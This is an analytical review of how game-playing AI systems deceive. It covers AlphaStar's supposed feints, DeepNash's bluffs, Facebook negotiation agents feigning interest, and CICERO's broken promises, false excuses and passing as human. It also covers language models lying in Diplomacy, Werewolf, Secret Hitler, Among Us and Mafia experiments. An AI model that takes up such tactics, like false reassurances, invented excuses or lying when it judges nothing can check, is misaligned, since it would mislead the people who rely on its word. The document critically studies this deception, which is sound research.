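Take an extreme case in which each side has 100 units, only one target really matters, and the attacker's score is her lead in units there. Suppose also that the reports are almost always right. If she always sent everyone to the real target, the defender would match her and her lead would be zero. In equilibrium, he sends 75 units where the report points and 25 to the other target, which leaves her two equally good options:

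- She sends all 100 units to the real target, where they meet 75, for a lead of 25.
- She sends slightly more than half her units to the other target as a feint. The report then points the wrong way, and the 50 or so units left for the real attack meet only 25, again for a lead of about 25.

When scouting is good, the attacker mixes real attacks with very large feints so that the defender can't tell which he is seeing. When reports are unreliable, a small feint is enough. In the limit, a token force makes the report no more informative than a coin flip, so the defender splits his units evenly and the attacker leads by almost 50. Hendricks and McAfee predict constant small feints where scouting is poor and occasional large ones where it is good.

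Crawford objects that the sham army was cheap compared with a real one. He also asks why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais, which was the better target. His explanation is that some players are naive. Suppose that half of all defenders believe what they see, a fifth assume the opposite, and the rest are sophisticated. A sophisticated defender who sees troops heading for the main base knows that some attackers are honest and will strike there. Since losing the main base would be worse than losing the outpost, he guards it unless he thinks that most such movements are feints. If he sees troops heading for the outpost, he suspects a crude trick and again guards the main base.

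A clever attacker can exploit this by feinting at the main base and striking the outpost. She beats the believers and the sophisticated defenders, and gains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average. The reverse feint beats only the believers and gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, but it would be the better choice if there were a few more believers. If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, feints bring no advantage on average. So whether a learning program should feint, and where, depends on the opponents it trains against.

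### How AlphaStar learned to play

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in two stages, described in its January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*. First, a neural network learned to imitate anonymised human games, after which it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind then entered copies of the network into a "league", where they played each other and learned from wins and losses. DeepMind trained some to beat one particular rival and others to beat a wide range of rivals. The league ran for 14 days, during which each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. In December 2018, agents from this league beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none.

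DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement, in October 2019, introduced a new version that played anonymously on the public game server, with a limited camera view and stricter limits on its speed. This version's league included "exploiters", agents that tried to expose the main agent's weaknesses instead of learning to beat everyone. If the main agent had sent its whole army to meet every small force it saw, an exploiter could have learned to feint against it, and the main agent could then have learned to be more careful.

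Self-play alone was not enough to train AlphaStar, because an agent has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. DeepMind therefore steered the program toward human strategies throughout its training. Unlike Pluribus, AlphaStar started from human games, which include feints.

### Where the claim comes from

Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar's game data demonstrate that it has learned to feint. They cite no analysis of those data, only *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, a Vox news article by Kelsey Piper published on the day of DeepMind's January exhibition. They cite DeepMind's scientific paper for the program and its ranking, but not for the feints. They do not identify a game in which a feint occurred or say how many there were, and neither of DeepMind's announcements mentions feints.

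Park and colleagues add that these deceptive abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players, but this conflates two versions of the program. The January article describes an earlier version than the one announced in October, which achieved the 99.8% figure. DeepMind started the October version's league from imitation of human games, without using agents from earlier experiments, so a trick the January agents had learned may not have carried over. AlphaStar also ranked above 99.8% of active players but did not play them all. Scientific American reports that it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents. Park and colleagues do not estimate how many of those wins feints contributed to.

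The closest thing to a feint in DeepMind's accounts is a tactic that emerged in the January league, where agents sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy. Neither this tactic nor the professionals' comments establish whether AlphaStar feinted. TLO praised the October version for engaging and disengaging at exactly the right times. After his defeat, MaNa said he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions, which describes his tricks more than AlphaStar's.

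Observers can easily misread the purpose of a program's moves. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a match report from a StarCraft community site, lists AlphaStar's habit of building too many workers among the decisions that professionals would find questionable. DeepMind presents the same habit as a way to strengthen the economy that the agents discovered in training. Observers can disagree about whether even such a visible habit is a mistake, so one should be cautious about anyone's impression that a troop movement was a distraction.

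### Moves that look like feints

In a hypothetical replay, a dozen of AlphaStar's units march toward an outpost. They turn back when the opponent's army comes to meet them, and AlphaStar's main force breaks into the opponent's main base. There are several possible explanations besides a feint, which is what a commentator would probably call this move.

The units may have been making a real attack that AlphaStar called off. AlphaStar chooses its actions continually, so a force sent to attack can turn back when it meets a stronger one. On a replay this looks exactly like a feint, and TLO's remark about disengaging fits this explanation well.

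Another possibility is harassment, a raid that does enough damage to be worth making for its own sake, like the one by the two Oracles. A raid on the workers hurts the opponent even if his army never moves, but it may also draw the army away, so a single raid can be partly harassment and partly a feint. The units may also have been scouting, since a player has to send units out to see what the opponent is doing.

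Finally, AlphaStar may have copied the movement from human games. The human players were perhaps feinting, but the program may have learned only that units often go to that part of the map at that stage of the game. This explanation is harder to distinguish from feinting than the others, because if later training kept the copied move for drawing defenders away, the move functions as a feint.

Two questions would separate these cases: whether the program makes the move because the opponent can see it, and whether the move helps only if the opponent reacts. The second question follows from Hendricks and McAfee's model, in which troops sent on a feint are mostly wasted if the defender ignores them.

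| Explanation | Does the program make the move less often when the opponent cannot see it? | Does the move still help if the defender's army stays put? |
|---|---|---|
| Feint | Yes | No |
| Called-off attack | No | Yes, because the attack can go ahead |
| Harassment | No | Yes |
| Scouting | No | Yes |
| Copied habit | No | Not necessarily |

An experimenter with access to the program could answer the second question by saving a game just before the move and replaying it many times, with the defender's army free to respond in some runs and fixed in place in others. The first question is harder to answer because AlphaStar trained under the normal rules. If the experimenter secretly hid AlphaStar's troops from the opponent, the program's input would not change, so it would play as before even if the move was a feint. A fair test would retrain the program under rules that hide such troops and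 then check whether the move disappears. DeepMind has published replays of AlphaStar's games, which allow a rougher check of whether these marches are more common when an enemy unit is close enough to see them.

A program could pass both tests without any idea of what its opponent believes, because training reinforces whatever tends to win. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a paper on deception and scepticism, distinguishes deception learned by trial and error from deception that targets another agent's reasoning.

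A story that Crawford takes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* suggests a harder test. The general Kongming lies in wait for his fleeing enemy Cao Cao on one of two roads and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a decoy, takes that road, and rides into the ambush. Someone who reasons about the opponent's beliefs can switch between a feint and a double bluff like this one, whereas a program with a fixed habit would keep sending decoys after the opponent had stopped believing them. Even switching would not be conclusive evidence of such reasoning, since a program trained against both trusting and suspicious opponents might learn to do it by trial and error.

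### Bluffs in Stratego

Deception is easier to identify in Stratego, a board game in which two armies try to capture each other's flag. Each player can see where all the enemy's pieces stand, but not their ranks. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the higher rank usually wins. Because ranks are hidden until then, the typical deception is a bluff, in which a player moves a weak piece as if it were a strong one.

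DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by self-play without any human games, so it cannot have copied its bluffs from people. Perolat, De Vylder, Hennes and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, report that it won 84% of its games against expert human players online. In one of the bluffs they document, DeepNash used an unidentified scout, which has the low rank of 2, to chase an enemy 8. The opponent apparently mistook the scout for the 10, the highest rank, and lost its spy, a weak piece that can defeat the 10, by attacking the scout with it.

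The chase is better evidence of deception than anything Park and colleagues offer for AlphaStar. It cannot have been a real attack that DeepNash later called off, because the scout could never have beaten the 8. It worked only because the opponent misjudged the scout's rank; an opponent who knew the rank could have captured the scout. But one example shows only that DeepNash can bluff, not how often it does so or how much its results depend on bluffing.

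In 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky, Hu and colleagues presented a much stronger program in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. They report that it plays far above the level of the best humans and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. The program combines self-play with calculation during the game, as Libratus did in poker.

The program's strength alone does not show that it bluffs more than DeepNash, but game records could. In every game, the opponent identifies some of the program's weak pieces but not others. If the program often chases strong pieces with unidentified weak pieces but rarely with identified ones, its chases depend on what the opponent doesn't know.

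## Broken promises in negotiation games

The developers of Pluribus and DeepNash had no reason to stop their programs from misleading opponents. In games where players negotiate in words, developers have sometimes wanted an honest player even though the rules allow lying. Meta's Diplomacy program, CICERO, is the main example, though researchers disagree about how honest it was. Some of the company's older agents, built when it was called Facebook, show what can happen when developers don't try to prevent deception.

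### Facebook's negotiation agents

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging typed messages. Each side saw only its own values for the items, which added up to ten points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made them fluent but too willing to compromise. The researchers then trained them to score points in practice negotiations against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The agents also planned each message by generating ten candidates, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the candidate with the highest average score.

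Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which agents feigned interest in a worthless item and later "compromised" by conceding it. They conclude that the agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. In one example, the items are four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats are worth anything to the agent. It offers the ball in return for everything else. When the human refuses, it asks for just the hats, and the human accepts. The agent gets all ten possible points and the human gets six.

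The first demand could easily mislead, because people don't usually ask for things they don't want, but it isn't a lie, because it is an offer rather than a statement. The only false statement in the exchange comes from the human, who claims to gain nothing from a ball that is worth two points. Feigned interest is also hard to distinguish from simple greed, since the agent loses nothing by asking for the books. Lewis and colleagues give no count of such cases. The evidence would be better if agents trained to score points asked for items worth nothing to them more often than agents that only imitate people, and got better deals when they did.

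The agents also often started a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. According to the researchers, such messages often ended the negotiation in the human data, so the agents used these words to get their offers accepted. If so, the agents took a misleading phrase from human text and kept using it because it seemed to work. Human partners found it frustrating. The most heavily optimized agents reached a deal with people 57.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the agents that only imitated the human data.

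### What the rules allow and what the designers allow

Nobody had told Facebook's agents to be honest. Diplomacy's rules don't require honesty either, so a lie in that game is permitted deception.

Diplomacy's rules allow lying, but a developer can hold a program to a stricter standard, just as a human player can decide never to lie. If the program lies anyway, it has not cheated, but its developers have failed to control it. Whether that criticism applies to Meta depends on what the company tried to prevent and whether it succeeded.

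### How CICERO works

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe CICERO, whose two main parts are a planner that chooses the moves and a language model that writes the messages. The planner controls the language model through "intents", which are sets of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it is writing to.

Meta had records of 40,408 online games with 12.9 million messages between human players. To train a language model to write messages that match a plan, Meta needed to label each message with the moves it expressed. The moves players went on to make would be poor labels, because players lie and change their minds. If England promised to support a French army and then attacked it, labelling the promise "attack" would teach the model to write friendly messages when planning an attack. Meta's solution had five steps, the first two in training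 and the rest during play.

1. Meta trained a separate model to predict players' moves from their conversations. It used only a "truthful" subset of the data, in which an automated lie detector judged that players had not lied about their orders. This model then labelled every message with the moves the message seemed to promise, so England's false promise would be labelled "support".
2. The language model learned to write each message from its label, the state of the board and the conversation so far.
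3. In a game, the planner predicts what every player will do and picks a good move for CICERO in response. It learned through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play.
4. The language model receives the move that CICERO currently plans to make, along with a move for the other player that is both plausible and good for CICERO. It writes candidate messages to match.
5. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the planned moves or would be strategically harmful.

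CICERO recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version.

*AI Deception* describes CICERO as trained on the truthful subset, but that subset was used to train the labelling model. The language model learned from nearly all the messages, including the lies. CICERO was supposed to stay honest because its messages were tied to its intents, which covered only its planned moves. This connection was fairly close for the current turn, and experts who rated messages in 126 situations found 93% of them consistent with the plan even before filtering. The connection was weaker for later turns, because those intents came from a model that imitates human players and not from the planner.

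CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell CICERO's opponents that they were playing a program until the experiment ended.

### Three disputed transcripts

An article about CICERO on the news site Vice is headlined *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*. *AI Deception*, by contrast, calls CICERO "an expert liar". Park and colleagues went through transcripts of its games and judged whether its commitments were honest when made and whether it then kept them. They give three main examples.

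In the first game, CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated. They argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it made the deal with Germany before it made the promise to England.

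The order of events counts against a change of plan, although CICERO recomputed its plan between messages and could have changed it more than once. Imitation is harder to rule out, because the promise was conditional, whereas an intent is a list of moves. If the promise also concerned a later turn, the relevant intent came from the model that imitates people. So the language model may have written a reassuring promise of the kind human players often make, without the planner having any plan to make England believe it.

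Something like a motive to deceive could enter the system in one place. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that one of CICERO's filters favors messages that influence the other player's behavior in CICERO's interest. If the language model happened to write a false reassurance, this filter could favor it, though another filter was supposed to reject messages that contradicted CICERO's plan. The North Sea promise is the strongest of the three examples, and it may well be deception in the functional sense if CICERO regularly sent such messages. If CICERO was planning to attack England when it wrote the message, the promise was false from the start. Showing that it was a planned lie would require the intents behind the promise as well as the transcript.

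In the second example, CICERO, again as France, agreed with England on a demilitarized zone and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. The most natural explanation is that CICERO changed its plan. It had no mechanism for treating an agreement as binding, so it would switch as soon as attacking England looked better. The promise may have been honest when CICERO made it, in which case it fails only the second of Park and colleagues' standards. It could also have been a stock phrase, since human players often propose demilitarized zones. The description of the incident contains no evidence that CICERO planned the betrayal before it agreed.

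In a similar case, CICERO, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to betray it. This answer is poor evidence of why CICERO attacked, because its language model receives only the planner's moves, not the reasons for them.

In the third example, CICERO made a false claim unrelated to its moves. Its infrastructure had gone down for ten minutes, and when CICERO came back, a player asked where it had been. It replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped CICERO by making it seem human.

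The reply about a girlfriend is almost certainly imitated text. The planner deals only with moves, so it did not invent the girlfriend, and there was no plan that could have changed. The language model's inputs, as Bakhtin and colleagues describe them, also contain no information about server failures. CICERO therefore had no belief about its absence to contradict, so the reply was not a lie in the sense used here, but it was false and could deceive the person who read it. Meta also bears some responsibility, because it wanted to find out whether CICERO could pass as a human.

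### The developers' side

In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop CICERO, says that it "generally would not lie about what it was doing". He gives a practical reason, which is that each lie makes other players less likely to trust the liar in future.

However, Zijlstra also describes how CICERO misled people without lying. When CICERO had decided to attack an ally, the language model wrote candidate messages that were honest about the attack, but the filter for strategic value rejected them all, so CICERO sent nothing. If it still wanted the other player's help on the next turn, it would quite often apologize for not seeing their message in time and claim that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this excuse from its training data, where people who have been silent often say something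 similar. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as CICERO didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

The excuse is better evidence of functional deception than the claim about a girlfriend, because it recurred, produced a false belief and helped CICERO win. Park and colleagues quote CICERO's developers as claiming that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, but Zijlstra's account contradicts this. The CICERO paper's description, "largely honest and helpful", is easier to defend. The table shows how much the design still allowed.

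| Conduct | Diplomacy's rules | CICERO's design |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a move it does not plan to make | Allowed | Discouraged by the intents and a filter |
| Dropping a plan it has promised to follow | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keeping quiet about a coming attack | Allowed | Encouraged by a filter |
| Passing as a human | Not addressed | Intended, as part of the experiment |

Meta's other Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, plays a version of the game in which players cannot send messages. Zijlstra recalls a game in which he was Austria and Diplodocus was Italy. Diplodocus repeatedly gave his units support that served no tactical purpose, which he took as an offer of alliance. When he left himself a little exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. Copying the messages of human players cannot explain this, because there were no messages. However, Diplodocus may have changed its plan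 when the opening appeared.

### How often CICERO broke its word

A few transcripts aren't enough to judge how honest CICERO was overall. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which two to four humans played against copies of CICERO. This time the humans knew that some of their opponents were programs. They labeled each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and marked any message they received that seemed to them a lie.

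CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. To measure broken promises, the researchers used software that extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the moves players made. It flagged 0.76% of CICERO's messages to humans as broken commitments, compared with 1.2% of humans' messages to CICERO and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other.

The players had the opposite impression, suspecting 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies but only 7.1% of those from other humans. Their suspicions are weak evidence, though, because they correctly identified only five lies in the messages that humans sent each other. They also admitted to lying in roughly 5% of their messages to CICERO (273 lies) and 2% of their messages to each other (45 lies).

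The software also has serious weaknesses. Experts agreed with only about half of its flags, and it missed about three in ten of the broken commitments they found. It can't recognize a false promise of alliance, and it looks back only one message, so it might well have missed both the North Sea promise and the demilitarized zone. It also doesn't detect silence, which Zijlstra says is how CICERO usually avoided the truth. The study therefore doesn't refute Park and colleagues' examples, but it does make "expert liar" look like an exaggeration, since on the promises the software could check, CICERO was more reliable than the people it played.

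CICERO also did not depend on clever talk to win. It persuaded humans to change their moves in 10.9% of its attempts, while humans persuaded each other in 21.1% of theirs. In 180 games between copies of CICERO, those that could negotiate in English did not do significantly better than those that sent random messages from old games. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO is good because of the moves it chooses, and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

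### Language models at Diplomacy

A general language model that plays Diplomacy has no separate planner to keep its messages consistent with its moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in text so that any language model can play the full game, including the negotiations.

The researchers tracked the promises that four models made while playing France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from the negotiations and sorted them into types. Another copy checked whether the model kept them in its next orders. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

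| Model | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for another player's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The four models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises overall. These rates are not comparable with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, including the many that contain no promise.

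Every model broke promises to help far more often than promises to leave someone alone. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have some understanding of how much a promise would limit them, and break the ones that would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that the models made mistakes. To keep a promise of support, a model has to give a particular order correctly. The game engine rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were especially error-prone. A model can keep a non-aggression promise by doing nothing, so breaking one is better evidence of betrayal. Kimi K2 broke nearly half of its non-aggression promises, and Gemini broke less than a fifth.

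Even these figures are rough. GPT-4o's judgments agreed 84% of the time when the researchers ran it at three different settings, but it could be fairly consistent and still be wrong. A broken promise may also be a change of plan rather than a lie, as with CICERO. The software gives each model a private strategic diary, which could help distinguish the two. If a model wrote in its diary that it would attack Italy and then promised Italy peace, that would be much stronger evidence of a lie than the attack alone.

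In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues told models playing Turkey to win over hostile neighbors using an assigned method. Lying worked 11% of the time, more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Because the models were told to lie, the result measures how well they could deceive, not how likely they are to lie unprompted. The only model they had to persuade was Mistral Small.

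Negotiation may also restrain a model. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when neither could talk, but its lead nearly disappeared when they could negotiate. The researchers suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. They did not track o3's promises, so it is unclear whether o3 kept them.

Comparing models in this way does not show how much of the behavior comes from the model and how much from its instructions or its position on the board. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a set-up that could help separate these causes. Seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China, each with a persona based on historical and philosophical texts. If some copies kept their promises and others did not, the difference could not come from the model. Swapping the personas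 between positions would then show whether the persona or the position was responsible.

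## Lying by language models in social-deduction games

A werewolf, unlike a Diplomacy player, can hardly win without deceiving anyone, so experiments with social-deduction games mostly test how well language models deceive. Their results seem to contradict each other. In some studies the models lie readily and get away with it, while in others they stay vague or reveal their own role. This is partly due to how researchers score the conversations.

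### How a test works

A program called the harness runs the game. It deals the roles, prompts each player in turn for a move, and tracks who is still alive. The players are often copies of one model, which act as different people because the harness sends each a different prompt. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes a harness that tells each player only what that player would know and offers only currently legal moves. The harness also makes the models summarize earlier events within a length limit, since human players forget things too.

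Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, used a version of Werewolf with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who inspects one player's role each night, and a doctor who protects one player. One turn by a werewolf in the daytime debate goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model its role, its instructions to stay hidden and mislead the others, and the debate so far.
2. The model bids for the floor with a number from 0 to 10. Players who bid high tend to speak earlier.
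3. It reasons in a private scratchpad, which the researchers can read but the other players can't. In one example, it notes that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager.
4. It says in public: "Raj's hesitation is suspicious."
5. It labels its own statement as honest or deceptive. If the statement is deceptive, it also picks a type: omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication.
6. Every other player judges whether the statement was deceptive and rates its suspicion from 0 to 1.

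After the debate the players vote, and a majority can exile a suspect.

The harness updates a villager's suspicion by giving her new rating a weight of 0.7 and her previous suspicion a weight of 0.3. If her suspicion of the werewolf was 0.4 and she rates the remark about Raj at 0.9, her suspicion rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

Instead of asking the speaker, many researchers have a judge, usually another language model, read the record of the game and label what each player said. The remark about Raj is hard to label. Raj may really have hesitated, so the words may contain nothing false. But the werewolf knows who its partner is, and if that isn't Raj, its suspicion is a pretence. The scratchpad can help, like the private diaries in the Diplomacy experiments, but its notes are only more text from the same model and may leave out whatever led to the remark.

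### Counting falsehoods

The simplest test is whether a model will say something false when a lie would help it win. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models this way, using a scenario adapted from the board game Secret Hitler, in which a liberal majority faces a hidden fascist minority with a secret leader. Each model received an invented transcript of the earlier rounds instead of playing a whole game. In the transcript, the model was the Fascist Leader and would win immediately if the others elected it president. The other players demanded to know which side it was on, and the model had to write a speech.

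All 38 models lied at least once. Claude Opus 4 promised to address the question "directly and honestly" and then claimed to be a liberal. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it could lie because the system had no way to check.

However, a model is more likely to lie at least once if it is tested more often, and the number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model. A model that lies one time in ten has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials (1 − 0.9³⁰), but only a 19% chance in two. DeLeeuw and colleagues report a rate of 100% for leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but only two lies in ten trials for Grok 3. The Grok figure is uncertain, because a note to one of their charts suggests that the records of only two Grok trials survived.

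In the prompt, the researchers also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win" and to care about nothing else. The fictional assembly had a law against lying in speeches, but according to the prompt, nobody could detect a violation and the new president could pardon it. When the researchers renamed the teams Snails and Slugs, all six models they tested still lied. The experiment is good evidence that models of 2025 could produce an obvious lie when a game called for one, but it shows little about what they would do with less encouragement.

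DeLeeuw and colleagues also looked for signs of the lies inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each with an automatic label such as "deception and manipulation". Most features with such labels stayed inactive during the lies. Suppressing them did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from claiming to be a Snail when it was the Slugs' leader, although suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The labels may be wrong, so the lies may still leave traces that the researchers missed.

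The study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which models labelled their own statements, is more useful for its method than for its rates. They report in their summary that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns over 100 games, but in their breakdown by role, werewolves labelled 56 of 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. Villagers, who have no role to hide, labelled 107 of 150 (71%) as deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving things out. If so, the label measures caution as much as deceit and hardly distinguishes werewolves from other players. The breakdown also covers only 324 statements, compared with 7,320 in the summary.

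Outright lies were rare in the largest of these experiments. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which impostors kill crewmates while the crew tries to finish its tasks. There were 100 games for each of 11 combinations of crew and impostors, and every player was a copy of Meta's Llama 3.2. When a player reported a body or called an emergency meeting, the survivors talked for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject.

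Google's Gemini classed 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads while staying technically true. It classed 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and couldn't classify the rest. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more often than the two coders agreed with each other (73%).

These types are harder to tell apart than the percentages make it seem. One of Milkowski and Weninger's examples of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." If the speaker did the killing, the second half of the sentence is a lie. They also describe no category for honest speech, so the count may include ordinary vagueness. Crew and impostors alike gave little information, since about 98% of what they said was directives, such as suggestions to check a particular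 room.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but not from being evasive. This is plausible, but they tested only one family of models and had no version without safety training for comparison. A weak model that had lost track of events would also be vague.

The impostors won more often than the crew, but the number of equivocations, or vague statements, in a game had no effect on their chances (odds ratio 1.00), and neither falsifying nor concealing made a significant difference. Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

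### Being believed

A false statement helps a werewolf only if the other players believe it, or at least don't vote against her. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) was probably the first study to measure this systematically in language models. In the game, players are locked in a house and search for a key, while one of them secretly murders the rest. After each murder, the survivors talk and vote to banish a suspect. In one game, Sally said she had seen Lena kill Bryce in the hallway. Lena replied that she had been in the bathroom the whole time and that Sally was framing her. Tim, who had seen nothing, found Sally convincing.

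Discussion hurt the killers overall. When copies of GPT-3.5 played 100 games without discussion, the survivors banished the killer in 32% of them, compared with 43% of games with discussion. The innocent players gained more by sharing what they had seen than the killers gained by lying.

More advanced models were better at avoiding banishment when they played the killer. O'Gara compared stronger and weaker models in 24 pairings, and on average players banished the stronger killer in 36% of games and the weaker one in 51%. The stronger killers were no more careful about witnesses. Their advantage appeared mainly among players who hadn't seen the murder and had to rely on conversation, so better lying is a reasonable explanation. But the pattern had exceptions, such as GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4 on most measures.

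*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) later compared GPT-4o with people at Mafia, which is essentially the same game as Werewolf. GPT-4o played 35 games, each with two mafia members among ten players. Each copy of the model could decide when to send a message, as people do in a chat room. The researchers then gave another model, GPT-4 Turbo, the transcripts of these games and of 28 games between people whom other researchers had recruited online, and asked it to name the two mafia members in each game.

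| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Detector names at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Detector names both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Average messages per game | 269 | 73 |
| Average words per message | 110 | 6 |

The evidence is too thin to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people. The percentages combine 111 transcripts for GPT-4o and 87 for the humans, including transcripts that end on different days of the same game. Even if each transcript came from a separate game, chance could easily produce a gap of six percentage points. In the few games that reached a fourth day, the detector instead caught GPT-4o more often than the humans (78% against 62.5%).

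The conversations also differ too much in length for a fair comparison. Multiplying the averages gives about 29,500 words for a GPT-4o game and 430 for a human one. Padding may have hidden the liars in the GPT-4o games, while the human games may have given the detector almost no evidence. Kao and colleagues also count everything a mafia member says as a lie, so their score measures how well mafia members blend in. No person tried to catch GPT-4o, and a human player might still suspect a model that another model can't identify.

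Agarwal and colleagues asked the players themselves to detect deception. When players called a statement deceptive, the speaker's own label agreed 71–73% of the time. But by the paper's counts, about 72% of the judgments concerned statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive, so a player who made accusations at random would have been right about equally often. Players were no better at spotting fabrications, flagging 40.1% of them and 51.4% of the honest statements, although Agarwal and colleagues write that fabrications attract more attention than omissions do.

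Over the course of a game, average suspicion of the werewolves rose from 52% to 62%, while suspicion of the villagers stayed around 45%. The werewolves still won 70 of the 100 games. The villagers won 10, and the rest ended without a winner. The werewolves may have won so often because they lied well or because the villagers were bad at identifying them, and it is hard to tell which because the same unnamed model played both sides.

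Models did much worse at staying hidden when Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, had them play full games of Secret Hitler. Each round, the players elect a government that chooses a policy in secret, so a fascist can pass a harmful policy and blame circumstances or a colleague. The models often revealed their hidden roles by accident, and their games were about 40% shorter than human games. As fascists, they tended to damage their own side's position.

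Neither a written memory nor instructions to reason step by step improved the models' results, though Bauer had expected that more reasoning might help. When the models played as fascists, these aids lowered their win rates by up to 23.2%. The models also voted poorly. Llama 3.1 70B matched expert humans' votes 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a simple rule-based program.

This seems to conflict with DeLeeuw and colleagues' finding that models readily lied in a game based on Secret Hitler. Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to one of Bauer's models, was among those that lied. But DeLeeuw and colleagues asked for only one speech, at a moment when the right lie was obvious. Over a whole game, a fascist player has to remember what she has claimed, vote consistently with it, and avoid mentioning things that only a fascist would know.

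### Deception without words

In the original Among Us, impostors deceive largely by how they move, such as by standing at a workstation and pretending to do a task, or walking away from a body before anyone arrives. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, rebuilt the game in the three-dimensional world of Minecraft so that models could do this too. Two impostors and six crewmates move around this world, and the models see images of it. Impostors given only a first-person view made no kills in ten games, so in the main experiments every player also received a written map with the others' positions.

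Two of the researchers compiled a list of 23 deceptive acts, 11 of them physical, from 48 recorded games. Another language model then searched other games for these acts. It could also read short private notes in which impostors stated the purpose of their movements, whereas no such notes exist for AlphaStar's supposed feints.

Twelve models played 1,152 games against each other. The three most successful impostors bluffed about their role by pretending to do tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. Spoken falsehoods did not separate the groups as clearly. They made up half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deceptive acts, but it won only 46.9% of its games as an impostor. Kimi K2.5 also relied heavily on them and won 66.7%.

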